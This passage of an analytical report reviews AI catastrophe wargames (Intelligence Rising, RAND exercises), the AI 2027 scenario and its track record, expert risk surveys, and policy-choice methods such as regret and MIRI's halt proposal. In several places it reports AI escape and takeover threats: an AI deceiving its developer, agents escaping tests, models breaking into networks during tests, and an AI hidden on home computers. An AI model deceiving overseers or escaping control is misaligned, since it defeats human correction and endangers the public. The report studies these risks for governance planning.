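| One person decides | 20% | 5% |
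| All five must agree | 0.03% | 23% |
| Any three must agree | 6% | 0.1% |

A better design can reduce the danger of tyranny and the danger of an attack at the same time, as requiring any three people to agree does compared with relying on one. But choosing between three and five signatures involves a trade-off, because requiring five protects people better from their government and less well from terrorists.

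The figures also depend on the five people being independent. If a president appointed all of them, they might approve the same abuses, and the rule would offer little more protection than a single keyholder. Courts, opposition parties and the press would have to be strong enough to prevent such appointments, and to find out if the government had started using the network without asking for the keys.

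## What have exercises and earlier scenarios shown?

Arithmetic can't show whether five keyholders would act independently in a crisis, because that depends on how people behave under pressure. In a tabletop exercise, analysts can watch people make such decisions, although the players know nobody will die if they choose badly. Written scenarios can provide a different kind of evidence, because readers can later check any dates in them against what happened.

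### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about a race to build very powerful AI. Three facilitators ran almost 200 hours of games between September 2020 and July 2024. The players came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who were working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

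Players form four teams, usually representing the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It may keep its choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, often by rolling dice.

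The race ends with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. Several teams often finish on the same turn, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64 percent of the time, and three would all be safe only 51 percent of the time.

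In the games, companies tended to tell governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments. Players regularly stole AI models and research secrets from one another. Governments mostly reacted to problems that earlier AI had caused. The game's measure of global stability started at 7 out of 10 and could fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

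In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. A country that expects its rival's AI to dominate it forever may regard a first strike as self-defence, and the resulting war could kill far more people than foreign rule would have. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore came to believe that an agreement letting both democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy is critical.

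Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. The best results came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections. Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often prevented a catastrophe.

Once the final system was ready, however, no team delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game, and many of the players worried about AI safety in real life. This may be partly because a game has to end, so a team that waits probably loses its chance to win, and because no player has to live with the outcome. A real government would face the consequences, but it might also fear that waiting would let a rival win.

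The paper lists several limitations. The three facilitators designed and ran the game, co-wrote the paper and regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI.

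These limits affect some findings more than others. Players who represented China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those who represented the United States, but this is weak evidence about the real Chinese government because few players had inside knowledge of it. The finding that governments react too slowly partly reflects the game's design, which made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The paper also excludes games with a feature, added in 2023, that drew on research into policies for governing advanced AI and might have made government players more inventive.

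Another limitation of the game was that large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft had teams, while start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. The authors acknowledge that start-ups were producing the best AI. To surprise the players, the designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, but by 2024 the faster version had proved more accurate.

### RAND's games

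RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises start after a crisis has begun. The players usually act as senior US officials, and a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor asks them to work out what is happening and what to do. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that each scenario is both an acute emergency and a sign of where AI may be heading.

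In "Two Moonshots", for example, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months. An American company then says it already has AGI and wants immediate help from Washington. RAND ran this game six times, and Girven, one of the researchers, writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with the technical and geopolitical uncertainty. They had to judge whether the company was right about its own technology and how China would react, and misjudging either could make the other problem worse.

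RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" game, about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents, only four times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a biological crisis scenario and proposes capabilities that include ways to track the spread of dangerous technology, earlier warning of outbreaks, and better intelligence and counterintelligence. All of these take years to build, so a government that starts during an outbreak will not have them in time.

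A larger set of games, 26 in all, dealt with the economy. RAND ran them between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society, using two scenarios called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026), which draws on these games, mainly concludes that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly and overwhelm the existing safety net.

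The report describes a period in which economic stability, the public's acceptance of its institutions and technical control of AI might all collapse. An invented example shows how such failures could make one another worse. Suppose an unemployment fund collects $2,000 a year from each employed worker and pays $20,000 a year to each unemployed one. For every 100 workers, the fund collects $190,000 and pays out $100,000 if 5 are unemployed, but collects $170,000 and owes $300,000 if 15 are.

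The government can then cut payments, which makes people angry, or borrow, which becomes harder as the economy shrinks. It might also replace its own staff with AI to save money. If that AI malfunctions, officials have nobody to take over the work and must ask an angry public to be patient while they fix it. Better technical safeguards would help with the malfunction but would not refill the fund.

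RAND's games are good evidence that well-informed people facing these crises could not find adequate tools. They are much weaker evidence that AGI would cause job losses on this scale, because the scenarios assume severe disruption from the start. Players who thought the labour market would adapt had little opportunity to test that view.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and a literature review. Cibralic and her colleagues argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private companies do most of the advanced research, the technology changes faster than regulation, and many of the effects occur outside the state's direct control. They therefore examine how businesses and civil society could fill some of the gaps. A bank, for example, could train its staff to work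 by hand without waiting for a law.

### Playing the AI, and rehearsing the day after

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which players represent governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. A game can last more than six hours. The group drew on about 25 of these exercises when writing *AI 2027*.

The starting point varies. One game began with a US government that took the danger very seriously and led an international pause, much as in *AI 2040 Plan A*. In another, a developer withheld its best model for a time, and a single AI running on nearly half of the world's computing power moved far ahead of the rest. Later, conventional missiles destroyed many data centres. One participant thought afterwards the Chinese team had been too timid and might have done better by seeking a deal early.

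Having a person play the AI can expose mistakes that a team of officials would miss, because an intelligent opponent looks for weaknesses in their plans. But the result depends heavily on the goals that person gives the AI. Another participant wished the outcomes had depended less on how quickly the game master could judge each unexpected move. If a player proposes hiding an AI on a million home computers, the game master has to decide within minutes whether this would work, even though experts might disagree for years.

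Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios article of 9 October, reports that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are also privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin when a group of AI agents escapes from a test or a criminal finds a new use for a public model.

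OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, so by October 2027 at the latest. This prediction is unusually clear, though people could disagree about what counts as "major". People who build AI know things about it that outsiders don't, but they may also repeat one another's fears.

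According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies know that new regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. The planners expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly, but they also expect obstacles, including the economy's dependence on AI investment and the many models people have already downloaded.

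Briefing legislators in advance is useful because frightened legislators who know little about AI could easily pass a bad law. But these briefings also give the companies that may have caused the disaster an early say in how the country responds, and they don't help restore the water supply. RAND's players gave priority to tougher infrastructure, which would help hospitals and households whether or not the attack came from an AI company's model.

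### Gaps and probabilities

A single fire drill can reveal that an emergency exit is locked, even though there is no fire, but repeating the drill many times would not show how often buildings burn.

Tabletop exercises are better at revealing gaps in a plan than at showing that it has none. If two officials who know their real jobs each believe that the other has the authority to shut down a data centre, the plan has a real gap, even if the scenario is unlikely. Finding no gap is less informative, because the players may have overlooked one or the exercise may have been too easy.

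No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed its final deployment. If the games were independent and equally likely to include a delay, one might conclude that the true chance of a delay is probably below 7 percent per game, because at 7 percent there would be only about a 4 percent chance of seeing none (0.93⁴³).

That would only describe how often people of this kind, following these rules and with these three facilitators, choose to wait. More games would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to a real president, who has months to decide, thousands of advisers and a family to protect. Results decided by dice also just repeat the designers' assumptions. If the designers give a system a 50 percent chance of being safe, about half of the systems will turn out safe.

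Games can still improve a forecast indirectly. An analyst who had never considered that a losing country might bomb its rival's data centres will think of it after one game, and can then ask military experts how likely it is.

Exercises can also reveal problems that remain unfixed when a real crisis comes. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. Officials were confused about who was in charge, and the exercise showed that the country could not quickly produce enough protective equipment. The same problems occurred a few months later with COVID-19. Judging whether an exercise was worthwhile therefore requires knowing what changed afterwards, which published accounts of AI exercises seldom include.

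### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, almost month by month as it builds a series of AI agents that do more and more of its research. In March 2027 its third-generation agent becomes better at programming than any human, and research speeds up further. That autumn the company finds signs that its newest AI has been deceiving it.

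The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, but a small committee ends up with enormous power over the world. When the authors published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but that it would more likely than not arrive later.

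In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, the 23 months between the scenario's publication and the superhuman programmer would become about 35, moving the milestone from March 2027 to March 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario's main claim is that AI will accelerate AI research.

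The scenario was furthest off on that acceleration, with AI tools making OpenBrain's research 50 percent faster by early 2026. The AI Futures Project later said it had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, because the evaluation group METR had not yet published an experiment on the question. In that experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them. The project still thinks the benefit grew a great deal during 2025, but says it is hard to measure.

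Revenue was a miss in the other direction, as AI companies earned more than the scenario predicted. Some political and industrial predictions are harder to grade, and a few events arrived early:

| In *AI 2027* | Date in the scenario | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue grows very quickly | From 2025 | Actual revenue was higher |
| AI tools make research 50 percent faster | Early 2026 | The benefit was smaller than predicted when the authors graded it |
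| China begins to nationalize AI research | Mid-2026 | Chinese companies were still releasing their own models for anyone to download, though the state may have taken quieter steps |
| AI could hack its way out and survive on its own | January 2027 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, but had not shown that they could survive independently |
| A developer keeps its best model from the public | January 2027 | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating this as a policy |
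| AI surpasses the best human programmers | March 2027 | Not yet due |

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) grades 53 predictions one year after their publication. It counts 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 are "emerging", and 9 are not yet testable. The tracker adds the first three groups to get 27, or 51 percent. Leaving out the 9 predictions that are not yet testable would raise this to 61 percent, while counting only confirmed predictions would lower it to 26 percent.

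Counting successful predictions also gives easy ones the same weight as difficult ones. In April 2025 it was almost certain that AI companies would build larger data centres, but few people expected developers to consider withholding their best models so soon. The tracker compares Anthropic's Mythos model with Agent-2, the agent that OpenBrain withholds in the scenario. A reader who accepts this comparison will be much more impressed by the scenario than one who only counts successes.

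The pace has also increased since February. *AI 2027 Tracker* notes that Kokotajlo moved a median estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months for its mostly software-based tasks. The 65 percent figure may therefore understate how closely late 2026 resembles the scenario.

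Even a perfect forecasting record so far would be little evidence about the endings. Most of the successful predictions concern money and technical progress, which often follow trends that an analyst can extend. Nothing has yet tested whether a superhuman AI would want to kill people or whether a committee that controlled one would give up its power. Two analysts who agreed on every prediction up to 2027 would have identical records today, even if one expected extinction and the other expected a boom in medical research.

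### Two other dated scenarios

Kokotajlo had written a similar story, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It correctly predicted $100 million training runs, export restrictions on AI chips, and AI that reasons step by step before answering. It also gave a large role to AI propaganda, which has been less effective than predicted. This miss matters for scenarios of gradual collapse such as Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", which relies on years of AI manipulation to destroy public trust.

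Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in 2024. It forecast that AGI would arrive by 2027, that a US government project to build it would exist by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence would follow AGI rapidly. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* (2026) leaves the AGI forecast open, because AI had become good at programming but had not yet been shown to do research from start to finish by itself. The US government had become more involved in AI but had not launched the project.

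According to the scorecard, revenue is well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026, annualized revenue was roughly $25 billion at OpenAI and about $20 billion at Anthropic. But the industry's revenue had exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027*, so whether progress has been "faster than expected" depends on which forecast is used.

People also remember some scenarios better than others. If 50 writers publish different scenarios, one of them will probably look prophetic after two years even if all of them were guessing. Kokotajlo's two good records are better evidence than one, but a fair test would also include the many forgotten scenarios.

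### Forecasters, AI experts and the chance of extinction

Asking people for probabilities avoids some of these problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, in which 80 specialists and 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. Participants could win money for persuasive reasoning. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates were still far apart.

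The median AI specialist gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 percent among specialists and 2.1 percent among superforecasters. The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

Readers have reason to distrust the estimates of both specialists and superforecasters, since nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Specialists may have entered the field because AI worried them, and few of them have practice in assigning probabilities. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, such as who will win an election.

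The tournament did include short-term questions about AI, and both groups did badly on some of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that all its forecasts of AI test scores and computing power for 2024 and 2025 were too low. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist predicted 2030, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

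The specialists' smaller error is a modest reason to give their views on AI more weight. It doesn't show that they were right about extinction, since someone can expect rapid progress and also expect it to go well. But a superforecaster who put the risk of extinction low because they thought powerful AI was decades away should now raise that estimate.

In 2024, the institute published a smaller follow-up study in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed the question for eight weeks. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. Yet after the discussions, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive therefore can't explain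 most of the gap. The sceptics expected change to come more slowly and people to have more opportunities to correct mistakes. Optimists and pessimists differ over the same two points in most of the scenarios of cascading failure.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A slightly different wording raised the median to 10 percent. The question also combines two outcomes, so a researcher who expects everyone to live comfortably under machine rule could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die.

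Undheim (2023), in *Scenarios 2075*, surveyed 145 experts about cascading risks. The survey was part of a Stanford project that also led to Undheim and Ahmad's numerical model of combined disasters. The respondents did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, but they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Technology worried them most, especially AI, biotechnology and the combination of the two.

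The concern about that combination fits the other evidence, since engineered disease is one of the few routes to extinction that the RAND team could not rule out. The dates deserve less weight, because an expert in 2023 had no more basis for describing 2225 than an expert in 1823 had for describing today. A distant date may just mean "eventually". The survey also supported the five types of disruption that Undheim had used to build the scenarios, but people who are offered five plausible dangers may well agree that all five matter without having thought of them on their own.

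### Do stories of catastrophe distort policy?

Some scholars think governments already pay too much attention to such stories. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. They started with 233 search results, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and had at least two people read each remaining article. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Some articles treated AI consciousness or self-awareness as part of the danger without explaining why a machine would develop it. Few looked closely at infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

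Much of this criticism is fair. Several of the scenarios of collapse and tyranny rest on one analyst's intuition, and vivid details can hide a missing step. But the objection about consciousness does not apply to other scenarios. Critch's automated companies would ruin farmland whether or not they were conscious, and a faulty fraud detector can do harm without having motives.

The choice of articles also affects the result. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024. This left out the blogs, books and commentaries that they acknowledge dominate the debate, including much of the work that governments and AI companies read. It was a reasonable way to judge the academic literature by its own standards, but it can't show how good the best arguments are. The search also predates the incidents of 2026.

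Their political claim is that stories of catastrophe draw attention and money away from present harms, such as monopolies and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. As evidence of the stories' influence, they cite a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

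These examples show that the stories reached powerful people, but they are weaker evidence that governments neglected other problems as a result. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing, and the governor of California vetoed SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also say that Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, helped move existential risk to the centre of US policy, although he has publicly dismissed such fears and his firm campaigned against SB 1047. A better test would compare how much time legislators and regulators spent on present harms before and after warnings of extinction became prominent.

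The companies' rehearsals are a more direct reason for concern. If executives use an imagined disaster to teach Congress which laws it will need, they gain influence even if the disaster never happens. Independent exercises that include labour unions, hospitals and local governments would make it harder for one industry to choose both the problem and the solution.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give governments the opposite advice. They recommend assessing whether strict regulation might be necessary even before there is scientific consensus or compelling evidence of harm. In their games, governments that waited for evidence were always dealing with the previous generation of AI. Waiting is worse when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be alive to act on conclusive evidence.

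Other organizations have already started planning under uncertainty. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a two-day meeting at which 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations worked through two very different futures, looking for steps worth taking in either case. There was support for using taxes and public purchasing to share the wealth from AI, but participants disagreed about how likely each future was and how to pay for the response.

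The argument that planning can't wait is strongest for preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse. A hospital that practises working without its computers will benefit during an ordinary power cut, even if no AI ever attacks it. The argument is much weaker for measures such as constant surveillance or a permanent ban on public access to advanced AI. These could do serious harm if the danger turned out to be small, and the people in charge might refuse to end them. A government should need much better evidence to monitor everyone's messages than to run a drill, which even a scenario that nobody can yet confirm may justify.

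## How are the maps used to choose interventions?

A drill is easy to approve because it costs little, but governments also have to choose among measures that are expensive or that reduce one danger while increasing another. A set of scenarios maps the routes to disaster. Planners have several rules for deciding where on the map to act, and these sometimes lead to different choices.

### Steps that many routes share

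One rule is to block a step that many routes to catastrophe share. Suppose four routes have chances of 3, 2, 2 and 1 percent, and no two can happen together. The last three begin when thieves copy an advanced AI model. Criminals then use the copy to design a disease, a foreign government uses it to catch up in an arms race, or a general uses it to plan a coup. Better security that stopped 60 percent of thefts would remove 3 percentage points of risk (0.6 × 5), while a measure that stopped the largest route 90 percent of the time would remove 2.7 (0.9 × 3).

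This assumes that thieves who fail give up. If half of them buy or train a similar model instead, better security removes only 1.5 points, so the measure against the largest route is the better choice. Similarly, in Critch's stories, one company replaces another and the ending stays the same. Planners therefore need to ask how easily people could get around a shared step before trying to block it.

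A related rule is to prefer measures that help in most scenarios, even if they are not the best in any. In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations recommends using its scenarios this way. The rule also works for choosing research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists about 400 research questions and shows in which of four possible futures the most important ones matter. A good emergency plan would help in all four, and so would knowing how much computing power the most advanced AI will need. Other questions, such as how the US government could combine rival AI projects into a single national one, matter mainly in one or two.

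### Three layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), ask how a disaster starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. A different layer of defence applies at each stage. *Prevention* stops the disaster from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* keeps some people alive if it does. Then

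chance of extinction = chance that prevention fails × chance that response then fails × chance that resilience then fails.

With invented values of 20, 25 and 10 percent, the result is 0.5 percent. Halving any one of them halves the result, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest halving. Suppose the first halving in each layer costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. Three halvings in one layer would cost $7 billion, while one in each layer would reduce the risk by the same amount for $3 billion. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also conclude that investing significantly in all three layers is usually best.

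However, one shock can defeat several layers at once, as it can with the six barriers to extinction, and some layers may be nearly useless against a particular danger. For example, a remote shelter protects people from a virus but probably not from a superintelligent AI that is looking for them, so most of the effort against such an AI has to go into prevention.

The layers can be adapted to excessive state control. Prevention might mean keeping armies from depending on robots that obey one person. Response would come from courts, voters and soldiers who refuse orders, and resilience would come from free countries that remain outside the regime's reach. But a new ruler usually attacks the courts and the press first, so a response that looks strong today may have weakened by the time people need it.

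### Scoring three policies

Planners can compare policies by estimating how each one changes the risk of every endpoint, multiplying each risk by a weight for how bad that endpoint would be, and adding up the results. A lower total is better. The figures in this example are invented, and the weights are in the order extinction, state control, anarchy.

| Policy | Extinction | Excessive state control | Anarchy | Total, weights 10, 5, 2 | Total, weights 10, 10, 1 |
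|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 4% | 6% | 5% | 80 | 105 |
| Only governments may use advanced AI | 2% | 10% | 3% | 76 | 123 |
| Stronger independent oversight | 3% | 5% | 4% | 63 | 84 |

For example, restricting AI to governments halves the risk of extinction, so an analyst who looked only at extinction would choose it. With the first set of weights, it scores 10 × 2 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 3 = 76, which is slightly better than doing nothing, but with the second set it is clearly worse. If extinction has a weight of 10 and anarchy 2, the restriction is worthwhile only when state control has a weight below 6.

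Oversight has the best total both times. It lowers all three risks, so it beats doing nothing whatever the weights are, but it does not always beat the restriction. Someone who cares greatly about future generations might give extinction a weight of 100 and leave the others at 5 and 2. The restriction would then score 256, which is better than oversight's 333.

The ranking also depends on the estimates. If restricting AI raised the risk of state control to 7 percent instead of 10, its total with the first weights would be 61, slightly better than oversight. Nobody can estimate such risks to within three percentage points, but the table still helps people see what they disagree about. Two officials who both want to prevent extinction may disagree only about how much a government would abuse a monopoly on AI, which is also the main issue in Barak's trade-off between control and distribution.

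### Choosing without agreed probabilities

When planners can describe the possible worlds but can't agree on how likely each one is, they can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*. Regret is the difference between a policy's loss in a given world and the loss under the best policy for that world. In this invented example, losses include both the harm AI does and the benefits people miss.

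| Policy | Cost if AI is easy to make safe | Cost if it is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Slow down for ten years | 10 | 45 | 15 |
| Halt for decades | 35 | 30 | 35 |

If AI is hard to make safe, carrying on leads to a loss of 100, compared with 30 for a halt, so the regret is 70. Slowing down is never the best policy in hindsight, but it is always close to it, so the rule selects it. A planner who cared only about the largest possible loss would choose the halt, where the loss is never more than 35.

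A weakness of the regret rule is that adding a bad option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone proposes destroying every advanced chip, with a loss of 90 if AI is easy to make safe and 5 if it is hard. Its largest regret is 90, which makes it a terrible choice under the rule. But adding it to the options reduces the lowest possible loss in the hard case from 30 to 5, which raises the largest regret of slowing down to 40. The halt's largest regret stays at 35, so the rule now ranks the halt above slowing down, although neither policy has changed.

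Using rough probabilities can avoid this problem. With the costs in the table, slowing down has the lowest average cost if the chance that AI is hard to make safe is between about 15 and 63 percent. People who can't agree on a single number might still agree that the chance falls within that range.

### Warning signs

A government can also start with a mild policy and decide in advance what would make it change that policy. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, for example, tracks sea level and other indicators to help determine when to upgrade or replace the barriers.

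Planners should choose warning signs that an independent body can check, and attach an action to each one. For example, if a model copies itself outside its developer's computers, the developer might have to stop all large training runs until outside investigators report. A pledge to act "if AI becomes dangerous" commits nobody to anything, because it specifies neither a sign that can be checked nor an action.

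The alarm also has to go off early enough. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months means the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. If a law takes a year to pass and enforce, legislators have to start when AI can complete tasks only a tenth as long as those they consider dangerous. The danger will still look remote then, and many voters will think the alarm is false.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends several levels of response, so that weak evidence can justify a small step. Barnett and Scher note that false alarms do harm, that an alarm that comes too late may be useless, and that people interpret the same incident differently. It is therefore safer to agree on what a warning sign means before it appears, when nobody knows which company it will reflect badly on.

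### MIRI's four futures

MIRI is a research organization in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless people first learn how to control its goals. In May 2025 its Technical Governance Team compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them.
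- **US National Project.** The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide, as Aschenbrenner and others have described.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies continue to make most of the decisions, much as they did in 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** The great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to attack one another's projects.

The team rated each future for four dangers.

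| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is at least as good as every alternative in every column, so it ranks first however the columns are weighted. Its rank therefore depends on the ratings, which are the team's own judgements. The paper lists the assumptions behind them, including that it is very hard to give AI the right goals and that defences against biological weapons will often fail. Someone who thought AI easy to control would rate the national project as much less dangerous. The table also has no column for the breakdown of public order, and it doesn't score the benefits that people would lose during a halt, although the paper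 mentions this loss as a drawback.

MIRI's halt would have three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an escaped AI. They would then stop dangerous development for months or years while they worked out permanent arrangements. If American companies were far enough ahead, the United States could pause alone at first and use the time to negotiate. Otherwise China would have to stop at the same time. The third stage, a moratorium, could last for decades, although MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that narrower systems for biology and medicine could continue.

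The most obvious objection is that governments won't agree to this. Barnett and Scher accept that there is too little political support for a halt, so their main request is to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. MIRI staff have since drafted a treaty, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), that would stop dangerous research while people kept access to today's safer AI. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues write that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but they concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

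The ratings are for a world that has achieved a halt, but a government can only choose to attempt one. With invented harm scores of 10 for a successful halt, 40 for carrying on and 50 for a failed attempt that drives research into secret military projects, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 25 percent. If a failed attempt were no worse than carrying on, any chance of success would be enough. The risk of making things worse is a good reason to begin with the off switch, because governments could use its monitoring and emergency plans even if they never agreed to a halt.

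Past treaties are only modestly encouraging. Barnett and Scher mention the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Soviet Union secretly broke the weapons convention on a huge scale, and the Montreal Protocol was easier to follow because industry could develop substitutes. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI would be much more useful than these weapons and chemicals to the countries giving it up.

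Another objection is that a body able to shut down AI anywhere might become tyrannical. MIRI replies that every safe route to advanced AI needs some central control, and that many countries sharing an off switch would be less dangerous than one country imposing a halt after winning the race. The comparison is reasonable, but the danger remains, and MIRI rates every risk in its preferred future as low except harmful lock-in.

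### *AI 2040: Plan A*

MIRI's halt is only part of a theory of victory, because it gives people more time but mostly leaves open how they would later build powerful AI safely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) tries to give a complete one. The project recommends the scenario it describes, which it calls Plan A, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction.

On a Lawfare podcast, host Kevin Frazier called the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains its main rule in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the US government makes only good decisions, but all other countries act as they plausibly would, and try to thwart the United States when they have a reason to.

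In the story, after a series of alarming AI models, a president in the late 2020s concludes that nobody can control the race. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it shares some of these fears and is losing the race. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

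Companies keep training AI, but under a limit on its abilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. For years, huge numbers of these AIs work inside guarded data centres on how to give AI the right goals. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the answer, they let AI systems control matters such as nuclear launches while humans still decide policy, and AI later becomes superintelligent.

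Writing out each year exposed problems that a short policy paper could easily miss. For example, the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, so they would move even faster than before. The authors therefore want countries to destroy the data centres built under the agreement if the agreement breaks down.

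The exercise also showed why going too slowly might be dangerous. Arms agreements rarely last forever, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China or the United States might also have hidden the missing 1.5 percent of chips. The authors estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. As technology improves, people might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

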